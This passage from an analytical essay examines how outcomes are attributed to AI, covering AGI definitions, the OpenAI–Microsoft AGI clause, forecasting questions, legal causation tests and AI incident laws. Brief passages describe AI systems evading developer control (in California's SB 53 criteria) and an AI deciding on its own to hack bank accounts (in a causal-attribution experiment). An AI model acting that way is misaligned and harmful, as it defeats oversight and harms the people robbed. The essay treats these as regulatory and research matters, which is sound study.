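The but-for test cannot separate these two cases, because in both there would have been no virus without AI. They differ in who decided to release the virus, which is closer to responsibility than to causation. The reply is sensible, but it adds a condition about the AI's autonomy that the original definition lacked. The reader also described a company whose staff and many specialized AI tools together transform the economy. Again the definition seems to count this as AGI, although none of the tools is general. Any definition of AGI based purely on effects will have this problem unless it adds a requirement about the system.

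Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller successor to the competition and removed AI's effects from the definition of AGI. Open Philanthropy (2023) defined AGI roughly as AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at human cost or less. A laboratory could meet this definition with an unreleased system, so nobody would have to show that AI had changed the world.

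### Transformative AI

Open Philanthropy had defined transformative AI by its effects since 2016, when Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described it as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers often thought this meant a much smaller change, so Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charted six measures of human well-being and power through history. On these measures, the industrial revolution was a much larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars.

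Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways. The first depends only on capability and cost, and requires that AI could do, unaided, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. The second is that a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes "the most significant driver" of the transition. The third is that AI could do all the scientific work behind some other technology that "becomes widely credited with being the most significant driver".

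Ranking drivers is hard when they work together, as AI and fusion do in the example above. Whether AI is "widely credited" seems easier to check, since one can look up what experts say, but this tests what experts believe rather than what caused the change. Experts may also disagree for a long time. Historians still argue about how much of the industrial revolution was due to coal, high wages, science or political institutions, so a similar transition this century might still have no agreed driver in the next.

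The forecast date is ambiguous too. Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of being developed by 2036, but Muehlhauser explains that the effects only had to be more or less "locked in" by then, even if they had not yet appeared. Anyone checking the forecast in 2036 would therefore have to predict what would happen afterward. Karnofsky acknowledged that even the detailed definition left plenty of room for judgment. A grantmaker can use such a definition to choose what to fund, but two people betting against each other would need a more precise one.

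### Growth thresholds

One way to make the test firmer is to leave AI out of it. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had earlier used the time world output takes to double, distinguishing a doubling within four years from one within a single year. The two kinds of threshold are easy to convert:

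doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate).

Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, in four years at about 19%, and in 2.6 years at 30%. Corrections of a few tenths of a percentage point make AI's effect hard to find in productivity statistics, but they would hardly matter at growth rates of 19% or 30%.

A threshold of 30% growth also helps attribute the growth to AI. If the world economy would otherwise have grown by 3%, the other 27 percentage points need a new explanation, and changes in interest rates or migration are far too small to account for them. Other causes are still possible. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because it had recently begun pumping oil. The whole world could not grow this way, but it could grow rapidly while recovering from a disaster. If a war cut world output from 100 to 60 and rebuilding raised it to 78 within a year, growth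 would be 30%, though people would still be poorer than before the war. Counting only growth above the previous peak would exclude this case.

A growth threshold can miss transformative changes, and this flaw is harder to fix. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that annual growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3%. A 30% threshold would therefore have missed the industrial revolution, which Open Philanthropy uses as its yardstick. It would also miss a dictatorship that AI surveillance made permanent.

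| What happens | Future Fund, with the later reply | Karnofsky's detailed definition | World growth above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most work cheaply and output grows 35% a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People use a narrow AI tool to make a virus that ends civilization | No | Disputable | No |
| Output grows 35% in a year of recovery from a war, without AI | No | No | Yes |
| AI surveillance entrenches dictatorships and output stagnates | Yes, if the change is profound enough | Yes, if AI is the main driver | No |

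### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early.

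In December 2024 The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This test relies on profits, which depend on much besides what a system can do. If five companies had AGI, competition might push the price of its work down to the cost of chips and electricity, leaving none of them with $100 billion in profits. A company without AGI could conceivably earn that much by selling advertisements to a billion users. The reported wording also required only the *ability* to generate the profits, so the two sides could have disagreed about whether a sales forecast was realistic.

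In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), the companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI and would last through 2032.

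Unlike a formula, a panel could judge whether $100 billion of profit came from a system's general ability or from a strong market position, and whether "most" work includes plumbing and nursing. It could also deal with cases nobody foresaw when drafting the contract. American economists use a panel to date recessions for similar reasons. A popular formula defines a recession as two successive quarters of falling output, but the committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research also considers employment, income and sales. It counts 2001 as a recession, although output did not fall for two quarters in a row.

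But panels are slow and hard to predict. The recession committee announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. The October announcement of OpenAI's panel included neither the members' names nor the definition they would apply. The panel would have stopped OpenAI from deciding alone, but the companies could still have fought over what the experts should look for.

The companies changed the terms again on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) says it will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and its terms rely on dates and a cap rather than a definition of AGI. Willison infers that the clause is dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*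 also reports that it is gone. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), adds that the panel no longer exists.

In September 2026, after the terms had changed and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, which could have led to a dispute.

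### Forecasting questions about jobs

Forecasting platforms have the same problem as the contract, because someone has to decide who was right. On Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, the creator of a question usually writes its rules and resolves it.

Manifold's *AI creates more jobs than it eliminates worldwide by 2030?* will resolve to Yes if credible data, preferably from the International Labour Organization, show that the number of jobs "created due to artificial intelligence (AI)" exceeds the number it eliminates. Counting such jobs requires an estimate of what employment would have been without AI. It also depends on which jobs are attributed to AI. A broad count might include electricians who build data centers, while a narrow one might include only people who develop or maintain models. If no suitable data exist by the deadline, the question resolves to No. Some traders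 may have expected the data to be missing, so the 30% chance they gave to Yes does not imply a 70% chance that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates.

Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?*, which ended without a valid answer, has the opposite problem. The title names AI as the cause, but the rules only require a broad measure of US unemployment to reach 50%, or labor force participation to fall by half. A depression could meet either condition even if AI played no part. AI could also replace half of today's workers without meeting either condition, if those workers found new jobs.

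Metaculus' *Will the US employment-population ratio fall below the COVID-19 low* (2023) avoids disputes over the cause by counting a fall "due to AI or otherwise". Anyone can check whether the ratio has dropped below 51.3%, but a drop would not show that AI was responsible, since the ratio fell to that level in 2020 because of the pandemic. Forecasters put the chance of a lower figure in 2030 at 8%, but that covers a fall from any cause and is not a forecast of AI's effect on employment.

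Solflare's market on AGI itself, *When will any company achieve AGI?*, has an even looser test, since it requires only that a company officially announce that it has achieved AGI. Brockman was speaking personally and Huang was praising another company's model, so neither remark would clearly qualify. Like the Challenger count of layoffs, the market measures what companies are willing to announce.

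### Rewriting a question about mathematics

The Manifold market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires the AI to produce the whole argument autonomously, and "no new mathematical insights may be added by people". The proof must also appear in a peer-reviewed journal or be accepted by the Clay Mathematics Institute.

People could disagree about how these rules apply to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof even after a journal had accepted it. OpenAI described the proof as "produced by an internal OpenAI system", but its researchers had passed useful insights from one group of agents to another. A trader who bet on Yes would say that the insights came from the agents, while one who bet on No would say that choosing the useful ones takes mathematical insight. The No trader could also bring up the dispute over Buckmaster and Alpöge's private drafts, since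 the rules let people curate "publicly available training data".

Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* instead requires that the AI be "credited as the principal solver", so the answer depends on who gives the credit. The Navier–Stokes paper names a company as its author, and people have credited both Alpöge and Claude with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026.

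A better version would replace "insight" and "credit" with things that strangers can look up:

> This question resolves Yes if, before January 1, 2030, the proof checker Lean accepts a proof that settles one of the attached formal problem statements, and whoever ran the AI system publishes a complete log in which no person sends the system anything after the opening prompt. That prompt may contain only the problem's official description. The system may use anything it learned in training or looked up by itself. Otherwise, the question resolves No.

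Under this wording, OpenAI's September proof clearly does not qualify, because its researchers sent the agents further material after the opening prompt. The rule is meant only to identify work done without human guidance after the start, so it can exclude a system that did most of the mathematics. Some might find that too harsh, but both traders would know in advance what the rule excludes. They would still have to trust that nobody had deleted messages from the log.

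### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI is a poor milestone however it is defined. Building the atomic bomb was a milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects followed quickly, and they expect neither to be true of AGI. Whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends on the conditions in which it is used as well as on its abilities. For example, even a very capable AI cannot replace a medical researcher if people refuse to let it run experiments on patients. Laboratories can test a model much earlier with benchmarks, but it might do well on those and still be of little use in an office. They conclude that people can recognize AGI only in retrospect, after businesses have spent decades adapting to AI, and that a company's announcement of AGI is not a reason to act.

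Some later evidence supports them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well agents explore unfamiliar environments. With a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, according to the AGI Society. So even a laboratory result can depend heavily on how people deploy the model. The small productivity gains so far also fit their view that businesses adapt slowly. Their doubts about how much AI can speed up AI research look weaker after METR's findings at Anthropic, though they acknowledged that they could be wrong about this and called for early warning systems.

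A change can be worth preparing for even if it can be confirmed only in retrospect. Central banks, for example, watch orders, hiring and unemployment claims, and cut interest rates without waiting for a committee to confirm a recession. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* proposes similar signs for AGI, which it defines as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. The signs include AI agents that stick to a plan for hours in open environments, users who give AI longer and longer tasks, and adoption by people who are not enthusiasts.

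This definition also covers jobs that do not exist yet, which addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's further point that people will move to work AI cannot do. Some forecasters instead use a threshold of 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. That is easier to check because the list of roles is fixed, but AI could reach it even if nearly everyone had moved to new work.

Such signs help people plan, but they do not give a date on which a contract could end or a bet could pay out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem right that a declaration of AGI is a poor reason to act. When they wrote this, however, there was one important exception, because until April 2026 a declaration by OpenAI could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money.

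## Setting a standard for attribution

OpenAI and Microsoft ended their argument about AGI by writing dates and a payment cap into their contract. Regulators, courts and statistical offices often cannot rely on fixed terms like these, because their decisions depend on what AI caused. They can learn something from comparing the eight cases, and more from fields that have attributed harm to causes for decades.

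### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Level of attribution | Baseline | Best evidence | Main rival cause | Who has an interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | AI as a technology, or one deployment | Cuts the employer would have made anyway | Internal plans from before the cuts | Over-hiring | Employers |
| Young workers' jobs | AI as a technology | Less exposed jobs, or firms that use less AI | Employment records linked to AI use | Interest rates and the end of a hiring boom | AI companies |
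| Economic growth | AI as a technology | Past trends, or a model of the economy | Trials of AI on single tasks | Other investment and changes in the workforce | AI companies and investors |
| Energy (fusion) | One deployment | The same machine with a conventional controller | Runs with and without AI | Magnets and money | Fusion companies and their AI partners |
| Medicine | One model, or one company's software | Proteins with known structures, or ordinary drug projects | Public databases and trial records | Work by chemists and biologists | Drug and AI companies |
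| Mathematics | One model | The date of the next proof | Dated drafts and logs | Earlier human ideas and rival models | AI companies and rival authors |
| AI research | One company's deployment | The company's earlier pace | Internal data that outsiders inspected | Better training methods | The company and its investors |
| AGI tests | AI as a technology | Ordinary economic growth | World output figures | Recovery from a disaster | Parties to contracts and bets |

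For layoffs, young workers' jobs and growth, the main rival causes are economic changes that came at about the same time as ChatGPT. Researchers need comparison groups that went through the same changes with less AI. In fusion, medicine and mathematics, the rival causes are mostly other contributors to the same work, such as magnet engineers or the mathematicians whose method an agent extended. For a single proof, a record of who contributed what can help a great deal, while a comparison group is of little use.

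The evidence is usually better for small outcomes, like one tokamak run, than for large ones, like a year's economic growth. In most of the cases, though, the people with the best data have money at stake. Readers can't correct for this by discounting every company's claim by the same amount, because a company may gain from exaggerating AI's role to one audience, such as its investors, and playing it down to another, such as the labor department.

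### What courts do when the but-for test fails

Tort law, which decides who must pay for injuries, starts from the but-for test but relaxes it where it gives absurd results. In 1920 Minnesota's highest court heard a case about fires that had merged, one of them started by a railway engine. The court accepted that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. Many American courts came to call such a cause a "substantial factor".

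The phrase gives the right result for the fires, but jurors can read it in two ways. Some may think any real contribution is enough, while others may demand a large one even when the harm would not have happened without it. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements guide judges, dropped the phrase from its third Restatement of tort law. It went back to the but-for test and added a separate rule for harms with several sufficient causes.

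British courts use a test of "material contribution", especially for harm that builds up. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker had inhaled silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source. The House of Lords decided that he needed to show only that this dust had contributed more than negligibly to his disease.

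This standard fits some claims about AI well. If a company's AI spending and weak sales each strain its budget, both may contribute to the size of a layoff. But the standard is low and, like the NESS test, does not establish whether AI accounted for 5% of the lost jobs or 90%.

### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician who had helped link smoking to lung cancer, listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal. They are its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, whether the supposed cause came first, whether more of the cause brings more of the effect, its plausibility, its coherence with other knowledge, evidence from experiments, and analogy with known causes. Only the order in time is essential, since a cause cannot come after its effect. Hill did not intend the list to be used as a scoring system.

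The list suits claims about AI as a technology, which have been tested in many imperfect studies but no decisive one. The claim that AI reduced young workers' jobs, for example, does well on consistency but badly on timing, because the decline began before ChatGPT's launch. The Danish study is also evidence against a link between the amount of AI use and the size of the effect.

Plausibility deserves less weight for AI than Hill gave it in medicine. Language models can do a little of almost any office job, so AI is a plausible cause of nearly every change in office work. Hill's list is also less useful for a single layoff or proof, because the strength and consistency of an association can only be judged over many cases.

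### Comparing the world with one that did not warm

Climate scientists attribute extreme weather by simulating two worlds, one with today's greenhouse gases and one without the gases people have added. They count how often a heatwave of a given severity occurs in each. Suppose its yearly chance is 1 in 100 without the added gases and 1 in 20 with them. The attributable fraction is

1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8.

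Such heatwaves have become five times as frequent, and over a long period four in five of them are additional.

The same numbers can support a much weaker-sounding claim. If summer temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, warming of about 1°C turns a 1-in-100 summer into a 1-in-20 one. That summer is about 3.5°C hotter than the old average, so warming accounts for less than a third of the excess heat.

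Researchers disagreed about the role of global warming in the Russian heatwave of 2010. One team concluded that the heatwave was mainly natural, while another found that Moscow's record July would probably not have happened without warming. In 2012 Friederike Otto and colleagues showed that both could be right, because one team had studied the heatwave's size and the other its probability. Similarly, AI could make layoffs much more common while accounting for only a small part of each one.

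This method works for weather because scientists have a tested model of what the world would be like without the cause. The physical laws in their simulations hold with or without the added gases. Scientists can check the simulations against more than a century of measurements, then run them thousands of times to count rare events.

Nobody has a tested model of the world without AI. Economists can remove data centers from a model of the American economy, but they have no observations of a 2026 without the AI boom to check the result against. Companies also act on what they expect AI to do, whereas a forecast does not affect a heatwave. Measurements of 2023 AI systems are a poor guide to those of 2026, while carbon dioxide traps heat the same way it did in 1950. An attributable fraction for AI can therefore be far less reliable than one for a heatwave, even if it looks as exact.

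### Causal wording in laws on severe harm

California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. A disaster means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

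- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers must notify the state within 15 days if such a risk causes harm. They must also report some smaller events, such as a single death caused by a loss of control over a model.

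SB 53 does not define "materially contribute", but one of its exclusions supplies a baseline. The law does not cover the risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore cite a textbook with the same instructions, but not a rival's model that would have given them. This is sensible, because otherwise every developer could cite the others' models and none would have to report.

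New York's RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk the same way SB 53 does, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). An earlier version had a stricter rule for harm that a person inflicts with a model's help. According to *RTFB the RAISE Act*, the developer's activities had to be "a substantial factor" in the harm, and the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. Legislators dropped both conditions. A terrorist attack is seldom the probable result of releasing a model, so the old wording might have excluded some of the worst cases.

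The European Union's AI Act covers much smaller harms. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the causal link for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to sort job applicants. Under its but-for test, a malfunction is a cause if "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably would not have occurred, without it.

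An AI system can cause harm through a person's actions, as in one of the draft's examples, where a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI system misread a medical image. But the draft excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use of the system. Read literally, it also implies that if two AI systems misread the same image, and either mistake alone would have misled the doctor, neither system counts as a cause.

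Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses until December 2027, and for AI safety components in regulated products until August 2028. The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules, which developers can meet by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Developers who sign this voluntary code promise to report when they establish a causal link between their model and a serious incident, or "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that there is one.

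| What happens | SB 53 report? | EU report? |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model gives expert help with a virus that kills 60 people, and a rival model would have done the same | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but a public manual has nearly the same instructions | Probably not | Unclear |
| An unsupervised AI agent steals $2 billion by hacking banks | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal directs that theft step by step | Probably not | Yes |
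| An AI system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, and the patient dies | No | Causal link met, but medical devices have separate rules |
| A company dismisses 4,000 people because AI does their work | No | No |

The causal phrase makes little difference in most of these cases, where the answer depends on the kind and size of the harm or on how closely a person supervised the AI. The phrase matters more when somebody has to pay. The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 5224* (2025) would make even careful developers liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model, but only if the model "factually and proximately caused" the injury. "Proximately" also requires the injury to be closely enough connected to the model's conduct for liability to be fair.

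### Evidence that could single out one system

A provenance record is a log of prompts, outputs, edits and decisions that shows who or what contributed each step. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) distinguishes the activity, the actor who performs it, and whoever has the authority to act on the result. In the AutoResearchClaw system, for example, AI agents carry out the research, but a person decides at certain checkpoints whether they may continue.

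Zheng and colleagues also point out that formal authority can differ from real influence. If an AI system picks the three designs a committee sees, it has shaped the decision even though people cast all the votes. A good record would therefore include the designs the system rejected and what the committee knew when it voted.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls for complete provenance in automated science. King distinguishes assistants that work under close human direction from "AI Scientists" that form, test and revise hypotheses. Adam, an early robot scientist that studied yeast, expressed its competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that could distinguish them and updated their probabilities. With records of those steps, a reader could trace which result changed which conclusion. A chat log is much harder to use this way, because a model's stated reasons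 may not be the ones that produced its answer.

Payments may be a poor substitute for such records. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose an economy in which AI agents and human scientists trade resources and receive credit for their contributions. They expect hypotheses to become almost free while physical tests remain expensive. If they are right, most of the money could go to the laboratories that run the tests, even when an AI system's hypothesis was indispensable.

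One advantage of AI agents over human teams is that engineers can rerun their work. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) finds that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system, which includes the model's memory, permissions and search tools. In one of Jarmak's illustrations, a single planning error causes four visible defects. An engineer could test this by correcting the plan, replaying the run from that step and checking whether the defects disappear.

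Replaying the task many times with each plan is the closest that AI research comes to the climate scientists' comparison of two worlds. One replay is not enough, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If the agent succeeds in 17 of 20 runs with the corrected plan and in only 5 of 20 with the original, the original plan very probably caused many of the failures.

Dated records of which firm used which model are most useful for measuring effects on companies when access changes for reasons unrelated to the firm. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools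 to get around such blocks.

Interruptions like this can isolate the effect of one product, but they may overstate it. People who have organized their day around a tool get less done when it suddenly disappears than if they had never had it. They may also postpone work until the tool returns, which lowers output that day but not over the month.

A staggered release is a better way to measure lasting effects. A supplier could give a new model to a randomly chosen half of its customers three months early, while the other half kept the old one. The difference in outcomes between the two groups would be the effect of the new model compared with its predecessor, which is the evidence required to support a claim about one model.

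Attribution depends on keeping records. Under the AI Act, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The European Commission's draft mentions overwriting training data and modifying log files. Developers who sign the code promise to keep their incident documents for at least five years. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, explains that the relevant information is often scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident, so logging has to begin before any harm occurs.

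### How people choose between an AI and a human cause

People who judge the evidence do not necessarily follow any of these tests. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) presented British and American participants with a scenario in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100.

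When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user 82 and the AI 62. Yet they thought the harm would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, so a but-for test would have treated the two alike. In another version, the AI asked for money and a person chose to hack the banks. Participants rated the person over 90 and the AI under 30, which suggests that people hold a human more responsible than an AI for the same choice.

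The user's rating also depended on how the AI was described. It fell from 51 to 25 when Carro and Lagnado presented the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's actions were the same in both versions, and the ratings did not have to add up to 100. These experiments used one fictional crime, so the numbers may not apply to other cases. Still, a lawyer who presents an AI product as a chain of separate components might change how a jury sees the customer's role.

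### Six things to settle in advance

The checklist below is a new synthesis of the eight cases and the methods above, and no court or agency has adopted it. Before anyone knows the result, the people who will rely on an attribution should agree on:

- the outcome, including its size and date;
- the level of attribution;
- the baseline, including what would have replaced the AI;
- the threshold, meaning how large the contribution must be and how certain;
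- the evidence, and who has to keep it;
- the judge, who should not gain from either answer.

The threshold should follow the purpose. Let *p* be the probability that AI caused the change, *F* the cost of acting if it did not, and *M* the cost of failing to act if it did. Acting is better on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If an unnecessary inspection costs $1 million and a missed danger costs $99 million, a 1% probability is enough to justify a warning. In a civil case, an undeserved payment is roughly as bad as an undeserved refusal, so *F* equals *M* and the threshold is 50%, the standard known as "more likely than not". Whatever the probability, liability also requires a legal reason why this defendant should pay.

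Statistical offices do not need such a threshold. They should publish their best estimate with its range of uncertainty and keep the same definition from year to year. If they counted only the cases they were sure of, they would understate AI's effect, and the total would rise whenever record-keeping improved.

The origin of an idea usually matters more for assigning credit than what would have happened without it. The threshold for credit should therefore be based on how original the contribution was and how well the provenance record supports it.

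Compensation can rest on a weaker causal link than liability if a public fund pays and nobody has to be at fault. The United States came to accept a weaker link for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Under a 1962 law, they qualified only if tariff cuts were the main cause of the extra imports and those imports were the main cause of the job losses. No workers qualified for the first seven years. In 1974 Congress required only that imports had "contributed importantly", meaning they had to be an important cause but not necessarily the most important one. A fund for workers displaced by AI would probably need similar wording, since few layoffs can be shown to have AI as their main cause.

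### A fusion plant designed with AI

Imagine that a company opens a 400-megawatt fusion plant in July 2038. Its AI system had proposed a new arrangement of magnet coils, and the company finished the design in January 2031. According to a schedule from before the company used AI, the design would have been ready in January 2034, with a plausible range from July 2032 to July 2035. Construction took five years and could not start before July 2033, because no factory could supply enough superconducting tape until then.

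A scientific society wants to credit the source of the design, while a statistical office wants to know how much sooner the plant opened because of AI.

| | Credit | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The coil arrangement | The opening date |
| Level | The company's AI system | AI as a technology |
| Baseline | Designs known before the project | The same project with conventional software |
| Threshold | The system proposed the arrangement before any person did | None; publish the estimate and its range |
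| Evidence | Provenance record and a search of earlier work | The original schedule and suppliers' delivery dates |
| Judge | Physicists from outside the company | The statistical office |
| Answer | Yes, the system was the source | About 6 months, possibly none |

AI saved about three years of design work, but the project spent most of that time waiting for tape. Without AI, construction would have started in January 2034 instead of July 2033, so AI brought the plant's opening forward by six months. Running at 90% of capacity, the plant produced about 1.6 terawatt-hours of electricity in those months. AI would not have brought the opening forward if the conventional design had been ready by July 2033, and would have done so by two years if that design had taken until July 2035.

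New facts could change one answer without affecting the other. If the provenance record showed that an engineer had sketched the coils in a prompt, the society would credit the engineer, but the plant would still have opened six months early. If a rival model would have found the same arrangement two months later, the statistical office could not attribute any of the six months to the company's particular model, because the design would still have been ready long before the tape was.

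### Acting before the attribution is firm

A serious objection to this checklist is that collecting good evidence takes time, and a dangerous AI system could do more harm in the meantime. Hill faced the same problem in medicine. He thought slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, but only very strong evidence could justify making people give up smoking. Restricting the drug by mistake would do less damage, because doctors can easily prescribe something else.

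The AI Act similarly allows for a warning before a firm attribution. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and the first report may be incomplete, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Under the code for general-purpose models, a full root cause analysis can wait until 60 days after the developer resolves the incident.

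The opposite worry is false alarms. Suppose AI might have caused any of 1,000 incidents in a year but caused only 20. A screening rule that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others will produce 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each leads to a phone call and an order to preserve the logs, but not if one leads a hospital to switch off software its patients need. Too many reports can also hide the important ones, so the European Commission's draft limits reports about fundamental rights to significant infringements on a large scale.

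The threshold formula does not resolve this by itself, because it justifies acting on almost any suspicion if the possible disaster is bad enough. It is therefore better to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak suspicion should trigger only small, easily reversed steps, such as saving records, adding supervision or delaying a release by a week. Penalties or a permanent ban should require stronger evidence.

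Companies will also report suspicions more readily if a report does not count against them. According to act legal, the Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. This confidentiality probably encourages early warnings, but it keeps outside researchers from seeing the individual reports, which may contain the best evidence of what a particular model did.
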